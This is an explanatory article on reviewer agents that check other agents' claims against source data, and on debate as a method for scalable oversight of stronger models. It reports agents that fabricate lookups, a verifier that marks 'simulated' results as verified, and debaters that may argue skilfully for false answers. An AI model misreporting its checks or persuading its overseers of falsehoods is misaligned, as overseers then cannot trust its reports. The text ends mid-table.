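# Reviewer agents that check claims against source data, and debate as a method of oversight

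## What a reviewer agent is, and two things called debate

A reviewer agent is a language model that checks other AI agents' claims against the material those claims are about, such as a table, time series, document or code repository. It works inside a multi-agent system, in which several language models, each with its own instructions and often its own tools, split a task and pass results to one another. Builders add reviewers because these systems pass on mistakes as readily as findings. Debate is a related area of research in which models criticise one another's answers, sometimes to reach a better answer and sometimes to help a person or a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Readers can easily mistake a result about one of these goals for a result about the other.

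*BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure in its multi-agent system, where "workers" have tools and the "chair" that coordinates them has none. A question from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, asked which of four molecules has C3h symmetry, meaning a threefold rotation axis with a mirror plane at right angles to it. The chair passed the question to a worker that could search Google and Wikipedia. The worker reported that triisopropyl borate has this symmetry. The molecule actually belongs to the point group C3, which has the axis but no mirror plane. The worker made only hedged remarks about the other candidates, such as that the symmetry was "plausible". The chair chose triisopropyl borate because it was the only option reported without a hedge, and the system returned a wrong answer.

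The chair had only the worker's message to go on, and it treated the worker's confidence as evidence. Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to the division of labour, because when only one agent has a tool, the others cannot check what that agent reports. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) catalogues twenty ways in which teams of agents with private information go wrong, including one that fits this case, in which an agent treats a peer's report of evidence as the evidence itself. Source data is the original material a claim is about, not an agent's account of that material, however detailed.

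*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on, as when a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A language model, Claude, labelled the runs, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far human annotators would agree with it. They also examined only failures, so their figures don't show how often successful runs contain ignored evidence.

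### Errors that source data can expose

A reasoning error is a faulty step in getting from the question and the data to the answer. Most of the reasoning errors a reviewer meets are of four kinds, and a reviewer can use source data to find some kinds much better than others.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| False observation | The claim misstates what the source holds, or reports a lookup that never took place | Looking up the value or passage |
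| Arithmetic slip | The inputs are right and the calculation is wrong | Repeating the calculation on the inputs |
| Invalid inference | The premises are true and the conclusion does not follow from them | Source data, but only where the conclusion itself describes the data |
| Wrong method | The steps are carried out correctly but answer a different question, or leave out data the question needs | The task statement and an inventory of the available data |

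The borate claim was a false observation. Such errors are common in the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied. A little over a third began with one: 25 with a fabrication, such as a lookup result or a verification that no agent had produced, and 10 with an observation that an agent misread or dropped. The largest group, 40 runs, began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and a lookup helps less with those errors. The proportions are rough, since Wang and colleagues call these labels the hardest part of their procedure and expect a human check to change some of them.

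Errors of method are the hardest for a reviewer to catch, because every number in the output can match the data. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis agents, describes an agent that omitted required unstructured data and so drew all its conclusions from a biased sample. *Fail Loudly* (2026), which concerns silent errors in data analysis, describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without any condition for pairing the rows. A reviewer that only reran the agent's code would get the same table and find no error. Another agent in *DAComp* used the wrong formula for average unit price and reached misleading conclusions about which sales channels were profitable. A reviewer can catch this error if it calculates the average price from the definition and the raw sales figures, but not if it reuses the agent's formula.

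Invalid inferences are hard to check because the conclusion may lie outside the data. If an agent predicts that a rising trend will continue because it has risen so far, a reviewer can check the past rise but cannot yet check the prediction. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a reviewer that goes through the output claim by claim has nothing to test where a sentence is missing. *DAComp* describes an analysis of data on students with suicidal ideation in which the calculations were correct but the agent left out the limitations and the safety disclaimer that the task required.

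### The parts of a reviewer agent

A reviewer receives a set of claims. A claim is the smallest statement in an agent's output that one can judge true or false on its own. "Sales rose sharply after March because of the price cut" contains two claims: that sales rose, which a sales table can confirm or refute, and that the price cut caused the rise, which the same table probably cannot. A reviewer that passed the whole sentence would accept the second claim on evidence for only the first. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread among agents, similarly defines an error as an "atomic falsehood", a minimal claim that contradicts an external reference such as the correct answer or a verified tool output. Later agents reuse the context in which the claim appears, adopt the claim, and may reach a false consensus on it. The reviewer's main opportunity is to catch the claim before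 other agents build on it.

The second part is access to evidence. *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* (Trirat, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Debate, a system whose reviewers check claims about time series with one tool that looks up values and another that runs short programs. Other designs do part of the checking with ordinary software. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), the reviewer works with its own tools, and a separate validator accepts a number in a report only if a cited tool output or the original request contains it, or if the report gives its location in a cited paper. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of 65 defects that its developers planted, which is a good result but covers only the defects they thought to plant. The validator also checks only where a number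 came from, so it can accept a correctly sourced number that is the wrong one for the question.

Without this access, even a capable model may be unable to find some errors, however closely it reads the agents' transcript. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed multi-agent runs, which include most of the runs in the study by Wang and colleagues. Three experts marked the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them about 84 hours in total. Where an agent had used a web browser, they had to visit the websites themselves to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it. Language models were given only the logs, in some tests with the correct answer added. The best method for naming the responsible agent was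 right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. Those models date from early 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but they still could not check a website from the log alone.

The last part is the verdict, the label the reviewer returns for each claim. "Verified" means that the evidence directly supports the claim, and "contradicted" means that the evidence refutes it. "Unverified" covers claims that the evidence doesn't settle, including most claims about the future. Without this third label, a reviewer would have to treat claims it couldn't test as either true or false, which would be a mistake either way. A verdict also has to lead to a correction. In 29 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response to any deviation removed it completely. Typically, the system made a new plan and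 changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

### Collaborative debate and judged debate

In collaborative debate, several models exchange answers and reasons, revise, and settle on one answer. The practice goes back to Du and colleagues (2023), and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes it as round-robin discussion with majority voting. The aim is accuracy, which experimenters measure by checking the final answers against an answer key, and they usually compare the result with that of a single model working alone. BusMA is a form of collaborative debate, since its agents question and correct each other to reach a joint answer. Across twelve benchmarks it averaged 76.3%, compared with 70.5% for a single agent with the same model and tools. The gain was largest, 18.5 points, on an arithmetic puzzle where a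 peer can check each intermediate step. On one set of visual puzzles, BusMA scored 3 points lower than the single agent.

Discussion between agents can introduce errors as well as remove them. Peng and colleagues print, as an example of successful correction, an exchange about the probability that three randomly chosen corners of a regular polygon with 2n + 1 sides form a triangle containing the polygon's centre. The agent that writes code first gave a wrong formula. The chair asked how it had derived the formula, and the agent corrected it to (n + 1)/(4n − 2). The two then considered n = 1, where the polygon is itself a triangle and the formula gives a probability of 1. The code agent claimed that the centre does not lie strictly inside that triangle, so the probability must be 0, and the chair added this exception to the final answer. Peng and colleagues regard the exception as an appropriate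 caveat, but it is wrong, because the centre of an equilateral triangle lies inside it. The agents could have checked this case with a few lines of code.

Judged debate has a different purpose. It addresses the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In this literature, the judge is whoever makes the final decision, and in many later experiments it is a weaker language model. In some versions, a critic examines another participant's answer and says whether it is wrong and why. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody opposes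 it.

Experiments on this kind of debate measure how often the judge decides correctly, because the debaters are there to help the judge. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents tried to convince it.

The protocol that Elasky and colleagues use shows this separation especially clearly. One model, the proposer, writes an answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge then rules on whether the answer is correct. Because the answer is fixed before the debate starts, the debate can improve only the judge's ruling. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers could use better rulings to train better models, but their experiments don't include that training.

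A made-up example shows how one measure can improve without the other. Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 questions right and its overseer, unable to tell which, accepts every answer. Collaborative debate might raise the score to 75, but the overseer would be no better able to pick out the wrong answers and would accept all 25. Judged debate might instead leave the score at 60 but let the overseer reject 35 of the 40 wrong answers. Someone who wants correct answers should prefer the collaborative result, but someone who must decide which answers to act on may prefer the judged one.

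There are other reasons why a gain in one kind of debate does not carry over to the other. Collaborative debate assumes that every participant is trying to be right, whereas judged debate has to allow for one that argues skillfully for a false answer. Experiments with cooperative agents include no such participant, and they usually include no gap in ability either. Trirat and colleagues, for instance, used the same model in every role, so their results bear on accuracy but not on whether a weaker reviewer could keep a stronger analyst in check. Models of the same kind are also liable to make mistakes on the same items (correlated errors), in which case an overseer learns little from their agreement. In the other direction, a judge who does better with a critic than with a lone consultant has improved on consultancy, but this is no evidence that the whole arrangement gives better answers than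 the stronger model would alone.

A reviewer agent can be used in either practice. In a collaborative system, its verdicts feed into the joint answer. In a judged debate, the critic does similar work, but its findings go to a judge, who may or may not test them. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge tended to rely on the critic's objection and check less for itself. The chair in BusMA treated its worker's report on the borate molecule in much the same way.

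Anyone building a reviewer agent, or deciding whether to trust one, therefore faces three questions. How should they build it, from extracting claims to using its verdicts in a final answer? Does it reduce reasoning errors compared with a matched control, a system with the same model, tools and token budget but a different protocol? Can this kind of checking serve as oversight when the agents under review are more capable than the reviewer and may be arguing for something false?

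## How a reviewer checks a report, step by step

Trirat and colleagues published the prompts of TS-Debate, their system for answering questions about time series, so a builder can follow its procedure from the raw data to the final answer. The questions range from whether tomorrow will be warmer than today to what kind of heart rhythm a recording shows. Three analyst agents study the same series in different forms and exchange their findings. Three reviewer agents then check the findings against the data, and each proposes an answer. Finally, a synthesizer agent reads the reviews and decides on the final answer.

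An invented case makes the steps easier to follow. A company's monthly sales, in thousands of units, were:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 109 | 113 | 118 | 121 | 96 | 99 | 103 | 108 | 112 | 117 |

An agent writes this report on the sales figures: "A price rise caused July's fall. The second half averaged more than the first. Sales were up 17% over the year, so July did no lasting harm." The file also includes a company note that prices went up on 1 July.

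### What the analysts write down

TS-Debate starts with a step that uses no measurements. The model writes down what an expert would know about this kind of question, including typical ranges, a suggested way to analyse the data and common mistakes, but it is not allowed to answer the question. Every later agent receives this text, which Trirat and colleagues call domain knowledge.

The three analysts then work from different inputs. The text analyst reads the task and any documents that come with it. The visual analyst sees two charts, one of the series over time and one of its frequencies, which shows repeating cycles. The numerical analyst has no charts but can look up values, peaks and summary statistics, using at most five tool calls.

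Each analyst fills in a template of no more than 150 words. It restates the question, lists its observations and the inferences it draws from them, and says what it cannot determine from its own input. An observation is something a reader could check against the input. Analysts may not give a final answer. They work separately in the first round. In the second, each reads the others' reports and may revise its own, but is told not to drop an observation merely to agree with another analyst.

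For the sales data, the numerical analyst might record as observations that sales were 100 in January and 117 in December. The visual analyst might record two rising stretches with a sharp drop between them, and the text analyst might record the price change on 1 July. The claim that the price rise caused the drop should be listed as an inference. Under limits, the numerical analyst should write that sales figures alone cannot show why sales fell.

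A reviewer can use the template to decide where to start. It can look up an observation directly, and for an inference it can check which observations the inference depends on. The stated limits point to claims that it probably can't settle. But the analysts choose the labels themselves, and a model can list a guess under "observations".

### Splitting the report into claims

The reviewers extract claims from the analysts' last reports. The prompt gives them little help with this, just an instruction to check each "major claim" and an answer template with two lines for claims and a note to continue as needed. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, uses a more careful prompt with four steps. The model selects the part of a sentence that evidence could confirm or refute, rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, identifies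 the relationships it states, and then splits it into separate claims. The model may stop early and report that it found no verifiable claim or couldn't make the sentence stand alone.

The rewriting step matters even for the short sales report. "Sales were up 17% over the year" could mean that December's sales were 17% above January's, or that this year's total was 17% above last year's. The reviewer can use the table to test only the comparison between January and December, so it has to write that comparison into the claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, an extraction method that reports an ambiguity when the surrounding text doesn't resolve it, instead of picking one reading as other methods would.

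The same paper judges extraction by three standards. The original text must support each extracted claim, the claims together must cover everything verifiable in the text, and each claim must keep any context that could change its verdict. In its developers' own tests, 99% of Claimify's claims were supported by the original text. This figure measures only faithfulness to the text, and a faithful claim can still be false.

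These standards can conflict. A model has to add words to make a claim stand alone, and it may add something the author never said. *TriQua* (2026) found that claims from an extraction method called VeriScore stood alone more often than those from the other methods it tested, but were less often faithful to the source. TriQua's own method keeps qualifiers, such as a time or a condition, attached to the fact they limit. In the sales report, "in the second half" has to stay with "averaged more".

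Splitting can also lose context, which *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats as the main risk. Its remedy is to retest the evidence found for the pieces against the full claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports mixed evidence on whether splitting helps, and found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that the pieces are true exactly when the whole is. The practical course is to keep each original sentence beside its claims and check the whole sentence after checking the claims.

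### Checking and labelling

Each reviewer has the analysts' reports, both charts, the lookup functions and a tool that runs short Python programs. It gives every claim a verdict, and marks a claim "verified" if a single source directly supports it. The sales report has six claims to check.

| Claim | Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales fell in July | Look up June and July | 121, then 96 | Verified |
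| Prices rose in July | Read the company note | Rise on 1 July | Verified |
| The price rise caused the fall | None possible with this file | The timing fits, but it would also fit a stock shortage or a lost customer | Unverified |
| The monthly average was higher in the second half | Average each half | 105.8 against 110.8 | Contradicted |
| December's sales were 17% above January's | Divide one by the other | 117 / 100 = 1.17 | Verified |
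| July did no lasting harm | Compare the level and the growth before and after July | Growth of 4.2 a month in both halves, but December is still below June | Contradicted |

A short program can do all the arithmetic here in one call, and mechanical checks help most with claims of this kind. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which turns claims about company finances into formulas and uses a solver to test them against filed accounts. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

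A careless reviewer would pass the last claim in the table, because the report derives it from the 17% figure, which is correct. To refute it, the reviewer has to calculate growth rates that are not in the report. Sales grew by 21 between January and June and by another 21 between July and December, or 4.2 a month in both periods. So growth resumed at its old rate, but from a base 25 lower, and the lost sales never came back. If sales had kept rising by 4.2 a month after June, they would have reached about 146 in December instead of 117. The shortfall is close to 30 in every month from July onwards. Comparing January with December hides it, because the total growth before and after the fall was larger than the fall.

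The sentence is defensible if "lasting harm" refers to the growth rate, which did recover, so a reviewer should record which reading it tested. It should also separate the observation that December was below June from the figure of 146, which assumes that the earlier growth would have continued.

TS-Debate's reviewers give each claim a second label, which marks whether the claim matches the domain knowledge, violates it, or falls outside it. This label helps when the data can't settle a claim, but it can do harm when they can, because the prompt tells reviewers to reject any claim that violates domain knowledge. Suppose the model had written, as domain knowledge, that monthly sales rarely change by more than 10%. The claim that sales fell 21% in July would then be both verified and in violation, and a reviewer that followed the prompt would reject the most important fact in the table. A builder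 should give a direct lookup priority over general knowledge.

Each reviewer may make only three tool calls and normally uses one to find out what the dataset contains. That is enough to check twelve monthly figures. With a recording of several thousand values, the reviewer has to choose which claims to test, so the system's accuracy depends partly on that choice.

Reviewers also score each analyst out of 100, with 50 points for the quality of its inferences, 30 for its observations and 20 for honesty about its limits. They drop any analyst that scores below 40. An analyst's weight is its score divided by the sum of the scores, so scores of 85, 70 and 45 give weights of 42.5%, 35% and 22.5%. Observations earn points for specific detail, correct labelling and relevance, but not for being true. The answer template also puts the scores and weights before the verdicts, so an invented figure that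 is precise and properly labelled could earn its analyst a high weight before the reviewer has written down that the figure is wrong. Builders who copy this design would do better to ask for the verdicts first and base the scores on them.

### Claims about the future

Suppose the sales report had ended with "Sales will pass June's level in January." If sales kept rising by 4.2 a month, January's would come to 121.2, just above June's 121. A reviewer can confirm this arithmetic but not that sales will keep rising at that rate.

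TS-Debate's reviewers therefore begin by deciding whether a question concerns the observed period or the time after it. They check claims about the observed period against the data. For later times, the prompt forbids "verified" and "contradicted" and tells the reviewer to judge the reasoning instead. The main test is whether the cause of the trend will persist. Information about coming changes counts for more than past momentum, because a trend doesn't show when it will turn. For January's sales, a planned second price rise would matter more than five months of steady growth.

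This rule stops a reviewer from presenting an extrapolation as a checked fact. But the only check left on a forecast is the domain label, which records only whether the model finds the forecast plausible.

### From conflicts to an answer

After checking the claims, each reviewer records whether the analysts contradict one another. It can report no conflict, a conflict it settled by checking, or a conflict that remains open. A disagreement prompts the reviewer to use a tool call on that point. For example, if the visual analyst had written that sales recovered in the second half and the numerical analyst had written that December sales were below June's, the reviewer could settle the conflict with a lookup.

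The reviewer then matches its confidence to the evidence. It may answer confidently if the key claims are verified, fit the domain knowledge and conflict with nothing. If a key claim is unverified or a conflict remains open, it has to answer conservatively. The reviewer can easily do this in a sentence, but if it must choose one of three labels, such as "increasing", "decreasing" and "stable", it can express doubt only by choosing a different label.

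The synthesizer first checks whether the reviewers followed the method that the domain knowledge suggested, instead of counting their votes. It may reject even a unanimous answer if they didn't follow it. It scores each reviewer on five criteria, including whether they verified claims before accepting them, and it can make three tool calls of its own to check disputed points. If the reviewers disagree and it can't settle the question, it chooses the conservative answer.

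### How well TS-Debate performed

Trirat and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks from three public benchmarks. MTBench pairs financial and weather time series with news and reports, TimerBed contains sensor recordings to classify, and TSQA has several kinds of questions. The agents had to choose a category in eleven tasks, give numbers in six and answer questions in three. Every agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Each of the three runs used up to 100 items per task. Newer models would probably score higher, with or without the protocol.

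TS-Debate averaged 53.4% on classification. The best of the eight comparison systems, a single agent that saw the same charts and reasoned step by step, averaged 42.5%. On question answering, TS-Debate averaged 83.3%, and a single agent that saw the charts and answered directly averaged 72.4%. The automatic scorer for open-ended answers was lenient, passing 84% of a sample in which human annotators accepted 68%. But TS-Debate still led on the questions with exact answers, 81.8% to 71.8%.

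The results for numerical tasks are less clear. TS-Debate had a lower average error than the best comparison system, 10.9 against 17.3. But it was closer to the truth on 847 individual items and further from it on 888, a difference that chance could easily explain. Its average error was lower because it avoided some very large errors.

None of these comparison systems had lookup or code tools, so part of the gain may come from the tools rather than the reviewing. Trirat and colleagues therefore also gave the tools to an ordinary multi-agent debate. That system scored 39% on classification and 67% on question answering, against 47% and 83% for TS-Debate. This is better evidence for the protocol, but it rests on one run with 20 items per task. The three question-answering tasks have only 60 items in total, so the 16-point gap is about ten questions. Elsewhere in the paper, TS-Debate scores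 40.8% and 71.9%. With those scores, its lead over the debate with tools would be less than a third as large.

| System | Input tokens per item | Seconds per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with charts | 6,152 | 14 | $0.003 |
| Debate with charts | 26,499 | 25 | $0.013 |
| TS-Debate | 68,945 | 71 | $0.033 |

One answer from TS-Debate costs about as much as ten from the single agent. Trirat and colleagues recommend TS-Debate for offline analysis where mistakes have serious consequences, and report that two or three reviewers and two or three rounds bring most of the benefit.

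TS-Debate did significantly worse on two tasks that depend on exact local values. Its average error in filling gaps in a series was 18.3, compared with 6.7 for a single agent with charts. Its squared error in predicting the highest and lowest temperatures was more than twice that of the best comparison system. Its average absolute error for the highest temperature was almost the same as the best one, 3.52 against 3.51, so the higher squared error came from occasional large misses. Trirat and colleagues suggest that debate adds little when one accurate reading of the numbers is enough. The reviewers also could not help with filling gaps because a lookup returns only the values around a gap, which leaves them nothing to compare the estimate with.

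### What the verdicts reveal

Over the three runs, the reviewers issued 28,741 verdicts on 5,742 items. Each item received an average of about five verdicts, fewer than two from each reviewer, so most of what the analysts wrote received no verdict. Of these verdicts, 94.5% were "verified" and 1.6%, or about 460, were "contradicted". But around half of the classification answers were wrong, so there were roughly 1,450 errors on those tasks alone.

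These figures have several possible explanations. The analysts may have described the data correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion, as in the claim about lasting harm. The reviewers may have picked the easiest claims to confirm. They may also have accepted false claims, since language models tend to approve what they review. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs by school students, and found that the models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid.

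A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret. A perfect reviewer would mark 94.5% of claims as verified if the other 5.5% were false or impossible to settle. A reviewer that accepted 98% of true claims and 75% of false ones would also approve 94.5% if about 15% of the claims were false. To tell these cases apart, a builder needs a sample of claims that people have independently established as true or false.

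The unverified label was also rarer than it should have been under the rules. It accounts for the remaining 3.9% of verdicts, about 1,100. Roughly a third of the items, some 2,000, asked for a forecast, and they received about 6,000 reviews. If every one of those reviews had listed the forecast as a claim and labelled it correctly, there would be at least 6,000 unverified verdicts. In most cases, then, the reviewers either did not list the forecast as a claim or gave it a label the rules forbid.

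A weather question that Trirat and colleagues present as a success contains an error of this kind. The system had to predict whether the next day's mean temperature would rise, fall or stay within half a degree. The text and visual analysts expected it to stay stable, and the numerical analyst reported cooling. A reviewer looked up the daily means, found 24.05°C on 7 July and 22.75°C on 8 July, and marked the expectation of a stable next day as contradicted. The system correctly answered "decreasing". Trirat and colleagues point out that a vote among the analysts would have given the wrong answer.

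But both means come from the observed series, and the claim was about the following day, so the reviewer should have left the claim unverified under the system's own rules. The lookup did refute the impression that temperatures had been steady up to that point. Reaching the correct answer then depended on assuming that the cooling would continue.

The failure shown in the paper involves the same assumption. The daily mean temperature had risen from 5.8°F on 30 March to 13.3°F on 31 March. All three analysts expected further warming, and the text analyst added that mild, humid air was arriving. The reviewers recorded no conflict, correctly labelled the forecast unverified, and noted that it matched the domain knowledge. The system answered "increasing", but the temperature fell. The reviewers applied the rules better than in the July case, but the rules gave them no way to discover the mistake.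 The unverified label should at least have led to a cautious answer.

These two cases show that a correct final answer is weak evidence that the check behind it was sound, so a builder should examine verdicts separately from answers. Two cases are too few to show how often the system succeeds for a bad reason.

Trirat and colleagues did not test the system without its review protocol. They argue that the labels, conflict records and confidence rules run through all the reviewer and synthesizer prompts, so removing them would create a different method. They removed the tools instead, and accuracy fell. This shows that access to the data helps, but not whether the labels help a reviewer that already has access.

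They also report higher accuracy on items where the reviewers flagged a conflict than on other items. But reviewers are most likely to notice a conflict when the data can settle the question, and such questions may be easier anyway. Testing whether recording conflicts helps would require running the same items with and without that step.

### What checking claim by claim misses

If the sales report had consisted only of the sentence "Sales in December were 17% above January's," every claim in it would be true, but it would not mention that sales fell by a fifth in July.

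Asking the reviewer whether anything is missing helps little. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this by having model judges check clinical notes against transcripts of consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, one sound and one flawed. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the transcript, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. Across eight judge designs, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the wording, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judges usable for omissions.

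*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap in a simpler task. Models reviewed lists of acceptable answers in which the researchers had either planted two wrong entries or deleted two correct ones. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries and 10% to 15% of the deletions. The largest model narrowed the gap only by proposing many unsupported additions. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models struggled to name deleted passages even with the original and shortened documents side by side, although a simple program could do the task. A builder should use such a program to find omissions where a report copies its source closely, as in a transferred table.

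For other reports, Fox and colleagues' remedy is to reverse the direction of the check. The reviewer first lists the facts that the source establishes, without looking at the report, and then asks whether the report contains each one, so that every possible omission becomes a question about a specific fact. On single notes, a pipeline that works this way caught 24.6% of omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that follows the same procedure caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. The best of the ordinary scoring judges caught 8.3% at a similar rate of false alarms. Reversing the check is a clear improvement, but it still missed most omissions, especially where the missing fact was mentioned in passing elsewhere in the note.

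For the sales data, the list would include the starting and final values, the June peak and the largest monthly change, which is July's fall. The reviewer would find the last two missing from the one-sentence report. It also has to decide which missing facts matter, since a good summary leaves out most of the data. Models don't do this consistently without guidance. When two models graded the importance of the same clinical details, their agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66. A builder should therefore write down in advance what each kind of report has to mention.

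Splitting a text into separate facts can also lose the order of events. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) divided summaries of novels and television episodes into events, shuffled the events and had a model write a fluent story in the new order. Each event was true to the source, but the story implied false causes. When gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, checked the facts one at a time, it scored 50, which is chance level. It scored 64 when it judged the text as a whole, which is still poor. Zheng and colleagues improved on the fact-by-fact methods by also checking the sequence of events.

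The same thing could happen in the sales report. If the company cut its advertising in September, then "The company cut its advertising. Sales fell by a fifth" contains two true claims but suggests a false explanation. A reviewer can catch this if it adds the dates to the claims and treats the suggested order as a separate claim.

Even a complete and correctly ordered report can mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues this about systems that translate statements into logic and accept whatever follows from true premises. A statement can pass such a test and still convey something false, because readers infer more than it says. *SoK* accepts that this is a real limit of formal checking, but a less serious one for arithmetic. Even so, most readers would take "up 17% over the year" to describe a year of growth. A reviewer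 can catch some of these cases by writing down what a reader would probably conclude and checking that as one more claim. For the sales report, the conclusion would be that the company ended the year selling more than ever, which the figures for May and June contradict.

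## What evidence the reviewer needs, and how independent it must be

All of these checks assume that a reviewer can notice something the analysts missed. It can do that if it has evidence they lacked, or if it tends to make different mistakes. A second copy of the same model reading the same text has neither advantage.

Suppose an analyst makes 20 errors in 100 claims, and a reviewer misses a fifth of errors. If the two make their mistakes independently, the reviewer misses 4 of the 20. If instead 15 of the 20 have a cause that also affects the reviewer, such as a misconception from training or a figure that neither has seen, the reviewer misses those 15 and one of the other 5, or 16 in total.

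Rereading does help with random slips. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it may get a sum wrong on one attempt and right on the next. A majority vote over several attempts removes some of these slips, but it cannot remove an error that the model makes nearly every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, 50 for each question and setting. On GPQA questions where at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was only weakly correlated with correctness. On 28% of the questions, gpt-4.1 gave consistent wrong answers to every student who tried them, even though the students wrote their own prompts. On average only two or three students tried each question, so that share would probably be lower with more students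 per question.

### Rereading without new evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had a model answer a question, review its own answer for problems, and then use the review to answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. For the last column, the experimenters used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right.

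| Test and model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction when an answer key was used so that the model revised only its wrong answers. Even random guessing would raise a multiple-choice score under that condition. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards another option, because the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant.

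They also compared debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a plain majority vote on GSM8K. When each method used nine answers per question, debate scored 83.0% and the vote scored 88.2%.

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) let the reviewing model search Google for factual questions and see the result of running its own program for mathematics. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose by 7.7 points with search and by 2.3 without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and none without it.

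The mathematics results fit this pattern less well. ChatGPT gained 7.0 points on average with the program's output and 5.5 without it, possibly because a mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so a second attempt without tools isn't missing evidence. The prompt may also explain part of the gain. Huang and colleagues found that some reported self-correction gains came from review prompts that explained the task better than the original prompt. On a constrained writing task, a better first prompt alone scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

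These models are all several years old. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and this reasoning often includes checking, so a separate review may repeat work the model has already done. Recent results are mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that Phi-4-reasoning, one such model, scored 74.0% on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, before an explicit revision and 78.3% after, but cautions that the improvement is not statistically established. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect may differ from task to task.

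*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gave small models the correct answer and asked them to improve their reasoning. Beyond a certain length, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy in both ordinary and reasoning models. The paper argues that a model that can't find its error when given the correct answer is unlikely to find it without that answer. Together, these results no longer support the claim that rereading is always harmful, but they give little reason to rely on it as a review.

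### Three reviewers with the same evidence

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of reviewers without independent evidence. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents decided whether a passage of evidence supported a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. They judged separately in the first round, and in the second they read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts. Under a fixed rule, any verdict shared by at least two agents became the outcome.

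Ji compared the panel with a single GPT-5 mini on 1,950 items from six benchmarks. Half of the items were supported by their evidence. Ji ran the panel in all six possible speaking orders.

| Benchmark | Items | GPT-5 mini alone (%) | Panel (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
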